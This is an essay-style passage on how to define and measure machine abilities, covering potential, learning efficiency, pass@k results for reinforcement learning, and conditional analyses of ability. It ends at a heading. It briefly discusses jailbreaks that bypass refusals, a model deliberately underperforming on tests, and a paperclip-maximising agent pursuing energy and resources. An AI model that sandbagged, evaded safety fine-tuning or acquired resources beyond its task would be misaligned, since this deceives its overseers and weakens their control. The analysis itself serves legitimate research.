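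Hernández-Orallo and Dowe stress that potential depends on the distribution of environments. For example, one machine might learn best from worked examples and another by trial and error. Suppose the first has a 90 per cent chance of learning to play bridge within 100 hours from worked examples and a 10 per cent chance by trial and error, while the second has chances of 40 and 70 per cent. If four environments in five offer worked examples and the rest require trial and error, the first machine's potential is 74 per cent and the second's is 46 per cent. If only one in five offers worked examples, the figures are 26 and 64 per cent. The machines are the same in both cases, so it makes no sense to ask which has more potential for bridge without specifying how common each kind of environment is.

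An experimenter could use the formula to measure a machine's potential by making many copies of the untrained machine, placing each in an environment drawn from $D$, and testing them at intervals. Nobody could do this experiment with children. If the test itself might teach the machine something, the experimenter can test a further copy and then discard it. However, the result estimates potential only for $D$, and each copy needs its own training, which may be expensive.

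### A computer that could learn anything

If a machine has the potential for an ability whenever *some* training would give it that ability, then an ordinary computer has the potential for every ability that any program could have, since somebody could install the program. Hernández-Orallo asks whether a universal Turing machine could acquire any ability if it were properly "educated" and we ignored speed, and whether humans could too, since they are in a way universal machines. He says that positive answers would be comforting, at least in theory. But they would also make potential trivial and useless for comparing machines, because every universal machine would have the same potential.

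If we count how quickly and how probably a machine would gain an ability, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do, a blank computer no longer has a high potential for everything. Speed makes a large difference. A person with enough paper could in principle carry out any program by hand, but at one step a second, it would take nearly 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps a second does in one second. Probability makes a difference too. If a blank computer receives random bits, the chance that the first 1,000 spell out one particular program is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and 1,000 bits is a very short program.

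This remedy works for random input but less well for the environments in which computers are actually used. My neighbour's laptop cannot play chess today, but if she wanted it to, she could download a chess program within a minute and would almost certainly succeed. If we draw environments from homes where someone wants to play chess, the laptop has an excellent potential for chess by the formula above. Yet it seems wrong to credit the laptop with a gift for learning the game, because the programmers did nearly all of the work and the laptop copied the result.

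Turing distinguished between being programmable and being able to learn. As Proudfoot (2017) recounts, one can program his universal machine to carry out any calculation that a human clerk could perform, but he took learning to be the key to intelligence. In 1947 he called for "a machine that can learn from experience", and he imagined educating it much as one educates a child. To distinguish the child from the laptop, we need to know how much of the ability the learner contributed, as well as how soon it appeared.

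### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, put this idea at the centre of his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy as much skill as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of training data. He therefore identifies intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills. It depends on the range of tasks, on the learner's *priors* (what was built in), on its *experience* (what training supplied), and on how difficult it is to generalise from that experience to the test. If we leave out the weights for different tasks and the averaging over possible courses of training, his formula has roughly this form:

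$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The laptop now gets no credit for chess. The program it downloaded already contains everything the test requires, so the laptop has nothing to generalise and the numerator is zero. A child who plays passable chess after hearing the rules and watching three games scores well, because she has to handle positions unlike any she has seen.

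The terms of the fraction are hard to measure, however, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain tasks, and no general procedure can find those lengths. In practice, testers can only try to limit how much the learner can rely on prior knowledge, for example by setting unfamiliar puzzles with a few examples of each.

Chollet's definition identifies intelligence with learning efficiency, which is also a disposition. A system manifests it by gaining other abilities, and can have it while nobody is teaching it anything. Aristotle's beginner doesn't yet know grammar but already has the ability to learn it, even when not using that ability. Chollet's disagreement with the view that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully is therefore about which disposition to call intelligence. On his definition, a superb chess program that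 can't learn isn't intelligent. But most people would call a mathematician intelligent if she could no longer retain anything new but still solved problems each morning that defeated her colleagues, and they would do so because of what she can work out now. A defender of Chollet could count working out each new problem as a brief episode of learning, but this makes learning much harder to distinguish from ordinary thinking.

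### How the training allowed changes the ranking

Once machines can learn, a comparison between them has to state how much training they would receive. Suppose that machine A solves 60 per cent of some set of problems and gains 2 percentage points from each unit of training, while machine B solves 30 per cent and gains 10. After $x$ units their scores are

$$A(x) = 60 + 2x, \qquad B(x) = 30 + 10x$$

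With no training, A leads by 30 points. The scores are equal when $8x = 30$, at 3.75 units of training, when both machines solve 67.5 per cent. With more training B leads, by 80 to 70 per cent after five units.

The formulas can't hold forever, because B would reach 100 per cent after seven units. They may also fail much sooner. If B stopped improving at 65 per cent, which it would reach after 3.5 units, A would already be at 67 and B would never lead. To know whether B will overtake A, we need to know how B would perform after training it hasn't had, and its early rate of improvement is only weak evidence of that.

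Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also discuss whether people should design machines to be intelligent or potentially intelligent. The example suggests that this depends on when the machine is needed. Someone who needs the problems solved now is better off with A. If both machines solve problems at work while they train, B takes about seven and a half units to catch up in the total number solved, twice as long as it takes to match A's skill. A buyer who doesn't yet know what the problems will be has more reason to choose the fast learner, although B's future abilities then depend on whoever trains it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe analyse the potential of environments as well as machines, which is reasonable because a poor curriculum could waste B's advantage entirely.

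### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The distinction between an ability not in use and one not yet acquired has become important in a dispute about how language models learn to reason. A *base model* has learned from a large amount of text to predict how text continues. Developers can train it further with *reinforcement learning*. In the version at issue, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the correct ones more probable. The model becomes much better at mathematics and programming. The dispute is about whether it has acquired abilities that the base model lacked or has only become more reliable at what the base model could already do.

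Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second answer in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Testers usually report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts, because a model that fails a few times may still be able to solve the problem. They tested versions of Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 with up to 32 billion weights on six sets of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and on geometry with pictures. The models received the same instructions before and after reinforcement learning, without worked examples.

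With one attempt, the trained models did much better. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The table gives the results of training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on those and on 821 others. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

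| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, any of 256 | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, any of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The success rate of single attempts roughly quadrupled on the training problems and nearly tripled on the others, but the share of problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. They conclude that the trained models'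 reasoning abilities come from the base model and don't go beyond it.

Some of their evidence is weaker than this conclusion. They claim that the base models win on every benchmark when $k$ is large, but their results include exceptions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and on a set of 500 mathematics problems, all six trained models solved between one and six more problems than the base model when each was allowed 256 attempts per problem. To show that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions, they measured the probability of those solutions under the base model, but only for two problems.

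Their explanation is more persuasive. The training can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, and they drew eight attempts per problem in their own training runs. If the base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least one of the eight succeeds. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance, that figure falls below 1 per cent. So the training strengthens methods that already work fairly often, and the model may give up others that it used to try occasionally.

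However, training that supplies only a verdict of right or wrong can produce new abilities, at least in a game where random moves sometimes win, so such sparse feedback doesn't prove that the ability was there already. Yue and colleagues contrast their results with AlphaGo Zero, a program that started without any knowledge of how to play Go well, learned from the results of games against itself, and kept improving, eventually to a superhuman level.

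### How many attempts can flatter

If the attempts are independent and each has probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts will succeed at least once in 256 attempts 99.4 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts will do so practically 100 per cent of the time. The measure therefore barely distinguishes a model that nearly always fails from one that usually succeeds. About five of the weaker model's 256 answers would be correct, but someone without a way to check them would not know which five.

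Guessing makes this worse, because answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a machine that picked one at random would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. They took the school arithmetic problems that each model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. On the AIME, after removing questions that were easy to guess, they found sound reasoning for five of the six questions they could judge for the base model and four of six for the trained one. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of their result, although the AIME sample is small. Guessing is hardly a concern for the programming problems, since a guessed program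 would almost never pass all the tests.

The measure is still useful because it distinguishes a model with a small chance of solving every problem from one that always solves the same few, which an average score cannot do. But Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. This is the triviality problem again, with attempts in place of training. They reply, correctly, that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic, but they need such a limit for the same reason that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe need to count speed.

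Part of the dispute is therefore about where to put the threshold for having an ability. Suppose that training raises a model's chance of solving a certain problem from 2 per cent to 80. The model has acquired an ability if that requires success in most attempts, but it had the ability all along if one success in 256 attempts is enough. On Manley and Wasserman's proposal, we can say that the model had a slight ability and now has a considerable one. Wherever we put the threshold, there is still the factual question of whether reinforcement learning ever produces success on problems where the starting model had practically no chance.

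### The replies of 2025 and 2026

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a clear case of a model acquiring an ability. It uses a family of puzzles designed to need strategies new to the model, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved the whole family. Failing 128 times on a single puzzle would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability, because a model with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt would do so about one time in thirteen. But if the model failed 128 times on each of 100 similar puzzles, its typical chance was probably below about 0.02 per cent. Going from there to solving all of them counts as acquiring an ability on any reasonable threshold. The puzzles are artificial, however, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can produce a new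 ability, but not that it usually does.

The gains are smaller on more ordinary mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts and measures what share of them trained models can solve in the same number. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved only a modest share. Models that had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, a method called *distillation*, solved a significant share, though their training differed in other ways too. Yue and colleagues had also found that a distilled model solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts they allowed. In Aristotle's terms, distillation is more plainly a case of a pupil acquiring an ability from a teacher.

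Even a modest expansion in the problems a model can solve after training needs to be compared with the base model's results on a second set of attempts. If a base model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 36 per cent chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and the problem would then count as beyond it. The same model would have a 64 per cent chance of solving the problem in another 1,024 attempts, so some problems would seem to become solvable without any further training.

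*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. It tracks individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems that it had solved became unsolvable, so the total fell and hid the gains. Training only on cases in which all eight attempts had failed raised the total at 256 attempts above the base model's, while training on cases with more successes could lower it. If this is right, Yue and colleagues correctly observed that coverage shrinks under standard training, but were wrong to infer that the model acquires nothing new. Their claim concerned the methods of early 2025, and they left open whether more training would change the result.

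Other evidence supports their view of what typically happens when a model already has some chance of success. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model got them wrong when it was set to always choose the most likely next piece of text. When the researchers let it vary its choices, it solved these problems in 23.5 per cent of single attempts, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Because the base model could already solve these problems, they provide little evidence about the limits of what reinforcement learning can do.

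Much of the early improvement in that work came from the model learning to put its answer in the format a strict marking program requires, rather than from better arithmetic. The base model had often found the right answer but lost the mark because of how it wrote it down. Training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30 to 41 per cent, a modest but real gain in reasoning.

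## What "if it tried" means for a machine

A pupil who hands in a blank exam paper may be able to answer every question on it. We say that she could have answered them if she had tried, and we don't judge her ability by her mark. A language model can also fail at a task it is able to do, for example because it refuses or because the prompt leads it to do something else. But the meaning of "if it had tried" is much less clear for a model than for a pupil.

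### The man who cannot try

On the *conditional analysis* of ability, someone can do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried:

$$S \text{ can do } X \iff (S \text{ tries to do } X \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S \text{ does } X)$$

David Hume had a similar idea, and G. E. Moore proposed a version in 1912 with "chose" in place of "tried". Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, explains why later philosophers preferred "tried". We do some things without first choosing to do them, and choosing can get in the way of a skilled performance, so "tried" requires fewer assumptions about how people act. On the usual account, trying is the action itself, not a separate event before it, and calling it trying leaves open whether it succeeds.

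The analysis captures the difference between what someone can do and what might merely happen. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, give the example of Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. She might hit the bull's-eye by a fluke, but we would hesitate to say that she can hit it. She can say "The world is everything that is the case", although she is very unlikely to. She would succeed if she tried to say the sentence, but she might not if she tried to hit the bull's-eye.

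Someone can have an ability even when the conditional is false. In a case from J. L. Austin, a skilled golfer misses an easy shot that he had the ability to make. Similarly, someone who can breathe normally may start to breathe oddly when they try to. The *Chisholm-Lehrer objection*, named after Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer, uses a case where the conditional is true but the ability is missing. Someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them and can't bring himself to take one. He would succeed if he tried, because there is nothing wrong with his arm.

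Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, prefers the example of a patient in a coma, who cannot raise her arm. To evaluate the conditional, we look at the closest situations in which she tries to raise it. She isn't in a coma in those situations, so she succeeds. Supposing that she tries therefore removes the coma that prevents her from acting.

### Available actions and success rates

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but allow the person to try something other than the action in question. On their *act conditional analysis*,

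$$S \text{ can do } X \iff \text{for some action } A \text{ practically available to } S,\ (S \text{ tries to do } A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S \text{ does } X)$$

This handles the breathing case, because someone who tries to work on a paper will breathe normally. It also handles the golfer if, say, a gust of wind blew his ball off course and he would have made the shot by aiming to the right of a certain tree. An action is practically available, roughly, if the person could reasonably decide on it given the goal of doing X or not doing X. Larry could not reasonably decide to take a sweet, so on this analysis, too, he can't take one.

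Usually the person must also know that the action would achieve the goal. Suppose a plane is falling and its console has 100 buttons. The seventh turns on the autopilot, and the others ignite the fuel. Lizzie can press any button, but she doesn't know which one is right. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, she should not say "I can". An engineer on the ground might still say she can, since she only has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore distinguish a subjective reading of "can", which depends on what the person knows, from an objective reading, which depends on all the relevant facts. If a model would solve a problem after one particular prompt that nobody has found, then on something like the objective reading it can solve the problem, although its users, like Lizzie, don't know how to get that result.

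Kittle replies that Larry may not know about his phobia. Larry could then think it over, reasonably decide to take a sweet, and find himself unable to reach for it. The action would be practically available and the conditional would be true, but he still couldn't take a sweet. Kittle thinks every repair of this kind faces a dilemma. If trying is just acting, then asking whether Larry can try is asking whether he can act, which the analysis was supposed to explain. If an extra condition doesn't explain that ability, it will let in more cases like Larry's, and if it does, it is already an account of ability and the conditional is unnecessary. The dilemma depends on equating trying with acting, so an account that gave "trying" a narrower meaning might escape it.

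Jaster gives up the single conditional and counts cases, much as Manley and Wasserman do for dispositions in general. An agent has the ability to do X if and only if she does X in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do X. The proportion is her *modal success rate*:

$$\text{modal success rate} = \frac{\text{relevant situations in which she intends to do } X \text{ and does it}}{\text{relevant situations in which she intends to do } X}$$

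A person's modal success rate differs from her track record, which covers only what has actually happened. A beginner who has thrown one dart and hit the bull's-eye has a perfect track record, but if she would hit it in only three of every 100 relevant situations, her modal success rate is 3 per cent. Similarly, one miss doesn't count much against a good golfer, because it is one case among many.

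The context decides which situations are relevant. Jaster points out that a juggler who falls into a coma can still juggle in one sense but not in another. If we hold only her skill fixed, the relevant situations include many in which she is awake, and she succeeds in most of them. If we also hold the coma fixed, she never intends to juggle, so her success rate is zero divided by zero. Jaster accepts that being able to do something requires being able to form the intention to do it, but leaves open what the ability to intend consists in. The success rate therefore doesn't settle the Chisholm-Lehrer objection by itself, but it does separate how often someone tries from how often she succeeds when she tries.

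### Maximal and typical performance

Psychologists who design tests draw a similar distinction. *Maximal performance* is how well someone does when doing their best, and *typical performance* is how they usually do. A typist may manage 90 words a minute in a short test and 50 on an ordinary afternoon. Lee Cronbach, whose textbook made the distinction standard, classed ability tests as measures of maximal performance and questionnaires about personality or habits as measures of typical performance.

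If nobody succeeds at a task without trying, the two are linked by a simple formula:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{tries}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{tries})$$

Suppose Anna attempts half of her tasks and completes 96 per cent of those, while Ben attempts all of his and completes 60 per cent. Anna completes 48 per cent of her tasks overall, so an employer who wants the most tasks done may prefer Ben, but Anna is more capable.

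An examiner who wants to measure maximal performance tells people to do their best, and most of them do. This is harder with a model, because the instruction is one more piece of text in the prompt and may affect the output in other ways. If a model deliberately did badly on a test, its score alone might not distinguish it from a weaker model. To use the formula for a model, we need some way to tell which of its outputs are attempts.

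### What a model must do to add two numbers

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machines without assuming that a machine is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents and says that objects have only dispositions and affordances, but ordinary usage is looser. Kittle collects examples, such as an enzyme being "unable" to digest certain proteins or a warmer atmosphere being "able" to hold more moisture. He uses them against analyses based on trying, since an atmosphere doesn't try to do anything. Harding and Sharadin respond to this kind of difficulty by giving "trying" a meaning that doesn't require a mind.

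Before testing whether a model can add two-digit numbers, we have to say what counts as adding them. Harding and Sharadin specify this with *queries*, the cases on which we test the model, and a success condition for each query. Here a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if its output matches the sum, 57. A *prompting strategy* turns the query into an input, for example by inserting the pair into the sentence "What is 23 + 34?" The test's *background conditions* include the prompting strategy and the way the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin identify the model itself with its architecture and weights.

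Poorly chosen queries make even perfect scores uninformative. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If all the vases are from the Yuan dynasty, his success is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Even a good test may not match how people will use the model. An accountant mostly adds numbers longer than two digits, so a test of two-digit addition would leave out most of what she needs. Harding and Sharadin therefore don't define ability by *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of queries with a scoring rule. They add that most abilities have no benchmark, and that some, such as writing beautiful poetry, may never have a good one.

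They think an account of ability should have three features. The first is *reliability*. The more reliably a model does something, the stronger the evidence that it can do it. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. Sooner or later it will answer "What is 23 + 34?" with 57, but it can't add.

An account of intelligence should also distinguish performance from ability, or *competence*. An art expert may spot fewer forgeries in dim light without losing the ability to spot them. Likewise, asking a model to show its working may raise its arithmetic score without changing its weights.

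Harding and Sharadin call the remaining feature *non-coincidence*. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer, but this isn't evidence that it can add. Real cases are less obvious. BERT, an earlier language model, did well at judging whether a conclusion follows from premises, largely by using simple rules such as accepting a conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples researchers wrote where these rules gave the wrong answer.

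According to Harding and Sharadin, people who build and test models mostly use a simpler idea, that a model can do X if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. This allows for abilities that a model doesn't always show, but it doesn't rule out success by coincidence. For example, if every prompt contained the correct sum, a model that merely repeated it would count as able to add.

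### When an output counts as an attempt

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional. A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds in doing X. As shorthand, they say the model "tries" to do X when this is the best explanation, but their argument doesn't depend on whether this is really trying.

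A good explanation lets us predict what would have happened if things had been different. Harding and Sharadin use this to give a behavioural test. An output is directed at X if it would change when we alter the input in ways that matter to X, and stay the same when we alter it in ways that don't. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If we replace 23 with 24, a model that is adding should change its answer. If we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead, it should still answer 57.

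The model instructed to output 57 fails the test because its answer stays the same when we change the numbers. A model instructed to output a random whole number from 50 to 60 has about a 9 per cent chance of answering 57. Its answer will usually change when we change the numbers, as an adding model's would, but it will also usually change when we only reword the question. About one random answer in eleven would stay the same after one rewording, and fewer than one in a thousand would stay the same through three.

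But the two conditions don't separate adding from multiplying. A model that multiplied would also give a new answer for new numbers and the same answer under rewording. As Harding and Sharadin recognise, the tester has to think of the rival explanation and find an input for which it predicts a different answer. Changing the pair to 22 and 35 works here, since the sum is still 57 but the product falls from 782 to 770. The phrase "ways that matter" also needs care, because replacing both numbers can leave the correct answer unchanged.

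A model can try to add and fail. Suppose it adds the units and the tens correctly but never carries, so it answers 27 + 38 with 55 instead of 65. It changes its answer when we change the numbers and keeps it when we reword the question, so it passes the behavioural test. It gets 55 per cent of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers right, because those pairs need no carrying from the units. But we could also explain its outputs as successful attempts at a different task, adding without carrying, and this explanation predicts them perfectly. If we accept it as the best explanation, the model never tries to add, and no systematic mistake could count as a failure. Yet a teacher who saw a pupil do this would say the pupil was trying to add. The definition needs a limit on how closely an explanation can be fitted to the mistakes, and Harding and Sharadin don't supply one.

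They acknowledge other limits of their test. It cannot distinguish two abilities that always lead to the same behaviour. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. They suggest that researchers may then have to alter the model's internal representations to see what the output depends on.

### Running the procedure

To find out whether a model can do something, Harding and Sharadin propose a procedure that for addition would go as follows:

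1. Draw 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, and count an output as successful if it gives the sum.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompting strategies.
3. Run the model on every pair under each set.
4. Use a test fixed in advance to decide which outputs were attempts to add, and discard the others.
5. See how often the remaining outputs are correct. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it can add.

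The table gives results for an imaginary model.

| Prompting strategy | Correct outputs out of 1,000 | Attempts to add | Correct attempts | Success rate of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 720 | 750 | 720 | 96% |
| Question with a request to show working | 891 | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Question with an order to output 57 | 5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Question with the correct sum supplied | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | None |

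The model can add, because its attempts succeed 99 per cent of the time when we prompt it to show its working. The perfect score in the last row is not evidence that it can add, because the model would repeat the supplied sum even if we changed one of the numbers and made that sum wrong.

Harding and Sharadin also say that if no set of conditions produces reliable success, the model lacks the ability. This follows from their definition only if the tester has tried every relevant set, and in practice testers try only a few.

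Discarding outputs can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of sums right and its mistakes are random, so it rarely makes the same one twice. If we reword each question once and keep only the answers that stay the same, we keep the 64 per cent of cases in which it was right both times and discard nearly all of its mistakes. The model then seems to succeed almost every time it tries. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, but this problem can arise however wide the range is. It would be safer to judge from the whole pattern of answers whether the model was adding under a given prompt, and then to count all of those answers.

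### Prompts and fine-tuning

The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain why different prompts improve results. In *few-shot prompting*, the user puts a few solved examples, such as "12 + 15 = 27", before the question. Without them, a model that has learned only to continue text might respond to "23 + 34" with another exercise, as in a textbook. The examples make it more likely to give a sum. Harding and Sharadin say that few-shot prompting works at least partly by getting the model to try the right task. *Chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, instead raises the chance that it succeeds when it tries.

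Researchers who study *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, already rely on the distinction. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that counted a jailbreak as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to answer a harmful request, such as how to build an explosive device, even if its instructions were wrong. The study did not define an attempt, but Harding and Sharadin's test could supply a definition.

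*Fine-tuning* is further training that developers give a base model, often using human ratings of its outputs to make harmful responses rarer. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often the model tries to do certain things and leaves its success rate when it tries unchanged. Suppose a model attempts 95 per cent of requests for abusive messages and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. If fine-tuning cuts the attempts to 2 per cent of requests but does not change their success rate, the share of requests the model fulfils falls from 85.5 to 1.8 per cent, although it is as capable as before.

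They give several reasons for this view. Such fine-tuning involves few updates to the weights compared with the earlier training, and the usual methods penalise large changes in the model's outputs. A little more fine-tuning can easily undo it, even unintentionally, and the right prompts can bypass it. The last two reasons are the strongest, because they involve seeing the abusive messages again. The researchers also suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by how much computation it takes to reveal it through fine-tuning. The less computation this takes, the more likely the model already had the ability.

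### A model that never tries

Suppose fine-tuning worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt abuse. Harding and Sharadin think we would then want to say that the model had lost the ability. But it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is the same problem as Larry's, which they recognise as the standard counterexample to the conditional analysis.

The account has a problem if developers have trained a model never to give the sum of two numbers, whatever the prompt. At the fourth step of the procedure, we discard every output, so there is nothing left to score. With its present weights, the model doesn't try to add on any input. To ask what it would do if it tried, we have to consider the closest situation in which it does, where its weights are slightly different. Harding and Sharadin treat a model with different weights as a different model, so the conditional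 would describe what some other model can do. They say they are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value.

Harding and Sharadin's solution, if the account needs one, is to borrow the idea of practical availability. The model can do X if some action is practically available to it and it would do X if it tried that action. They suggest that, for a language model, an action's availability depends on how probable the model makes the text that would carry it out. Suppose that our model refuses to give the sum of 23 and 34 but will give its last digit, 7, and then its first digit, 5. Giving the digits one at a time is available to it, and doing so gives the sum. If it refuses this and every other indirect route, then on this account it cannot add.

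This version of availability avoids Kittle's case of the man who doesn't know about his phobia, because it concerns what the model is likely to do rather than what it could reasonably decide to do. It also seems to avoid his dilemma, because the availability condition doesn't make the conditional redundant. A model may be very likely to attempt long sums but very unlikely to get them right.

But if a model refuses to add 23 and 34, and researchers find the number 57 represented inside it each time, it is hard to accept that the model cannot add. Harding and Sharadin allow success conditions that apply to a model's internal states, and under such a condition this model would be adding successfully. Whether it can add therefore depends on whether we count computing the sum as adding or require the model to state it. Someone who wants an answer from the model needs it to state the sum, but someone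 worried about what a thief could do with the weights has more reason to care about what it computes, since a little retraining might be enough to make it state the sum again.

### Fair comparison

HELM, a widely used framework for evaluating language models, deliberately gives every model the same prompts. Its designers avoid prompts written for a particular model and regard the wording of prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin object that this conflates what a model can do and what its users can do with it. A prompt that suits one model may hold another back, and the difference in their scores will then partly reflect the prompt.

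Kittle gives a human example for a different purpose. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Neither can do it in silence. No single set of conditions would show that both can do it, and calling either kind of music normal would be arbitrary.

Harding and Sharadin propose comparing models under the background conditions in which each is most successful. Suppose that on two-digit addition, model P gets 92 per cent right with a plain question and 93 per cent when the prompt asks it to show its working, while model Q gets 70 per cent and 98 per cent. P leads by 22 points on the plain question, but Q is better at addition because its best score is 98 per cent and P's is 93. Both would score 100 per cent if the prompt supplied the sum, but we ignore those results because neither model would be trying to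 add.

This seems right if the question is what the models can do. But the comparison is fair only if the testers put equal effort into finding good prompts for each model. A company that spends a month improving the prompts for its own model and an afternoon on its rival's will probably find its own better. If testers try many prompts on a small set of sums, the best result will be partly luck, so they should check the winning prompt on new sums.

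A buyer may need a different comparison. A company whose website will always send the model a plain question should choose P. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with *deployment-specific* abilities, for which we vary only the conditions that can vary where people will use the model. Such an ability can even rest on memory. Kevin lacks the more general ability to judge forgeries, but an auction house may be right to employ him as a judge if it handles only vases he has seen before.

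### Paperclips and staples

In all these tests, somebody has chosen the task. If we want to know how intelligent a system is in general, its own goals may make this harder to judge. Suppose a machine's only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. It runs its factories brilliantly and makes hardly any staples. Calling it stupid for this would be as absurd as calling a paperclip manufacturer stupid for not selling staples.

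We could ask instead how many staples the machine would make if staples were its goal. This is easy to understand if one part of the machine stores the goal and another plans how to achieve it, because we can replace "paperclips" with "staples" and leave the planner alone. We might not even have to change the machine. If we offered it a tonne of wire for every thousand staples, and it predicted that we would deliver it, it would have a reason to make staples in order to make more paperclips.

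Many systems may have no separate part that stores the goal. For example, a simple agent might choose between going left and going right by assigning a value to every position. If it gives the left-hand position a value of 3 and the right-hand one a value of 5, its starting position should also have a value of 5, because from there it can reach the better of the two. To make the agent prefer the left, we might raise the left-hand value to 8. But then we also have to raise the value of the starting position to 8, or the agent will underestimate what it can achieve from there. Changing the goal of a large network might require many such adjustments. If we got some of them wrong, the altered system would perform badly, and we might wrongly conclude that the original lacked intelligence.

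One proposal avoids changing the goal by looking at what helps with nearly all goals. A paperclip machine and a staple machine would both benefit from energy, materials and better technology. These are *convergent instrumental goals*, because agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue them as means. On this proposal, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them. An agent that uses good methods but is unlucky can still count as intelligent, because "tends to" refers to how it would do across a range of circumstances.

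The proposal gives the right result for paperclips and staples, but an agent's score still depends partly on what it wants. An impatient agent will not spend ten years building a power station, even if it knows how. An agent that wants to be destroyed as soon as possible has almost no use for energy, however cleverly it pursues that goal. Other goals could raise the score. If an agent wants objects that are, unknown to it, working quantum computers, it will acquire useful technology that an equally able agent with different goals would never build. The proposal is also little help in judging a system that only answers one question at a time, because such a system has hardly any opportunity to gather resources.

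These cases suggest that the proposal measures something closer to typical than to maximal performance. A gardener who only wants to keep a small garden tidy may acquire little energy or technology in her life. To find out whether she is less intelligent than a tycoon, we would have to ask how much she would acquire if she tried.

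## Where the system ends and its surroundings begin

The tycoon starts with money, staff and factories, and the gardener starts with a spade. Before we can ask how much either of them would acquire if she tried, we have to decide whether she keeps these things in the imagined situation. We face the same decision with machines, because a claim about what a system would do has to specify what counts as the system, and for a language model there are several possibilities.

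### What "the model" refers to

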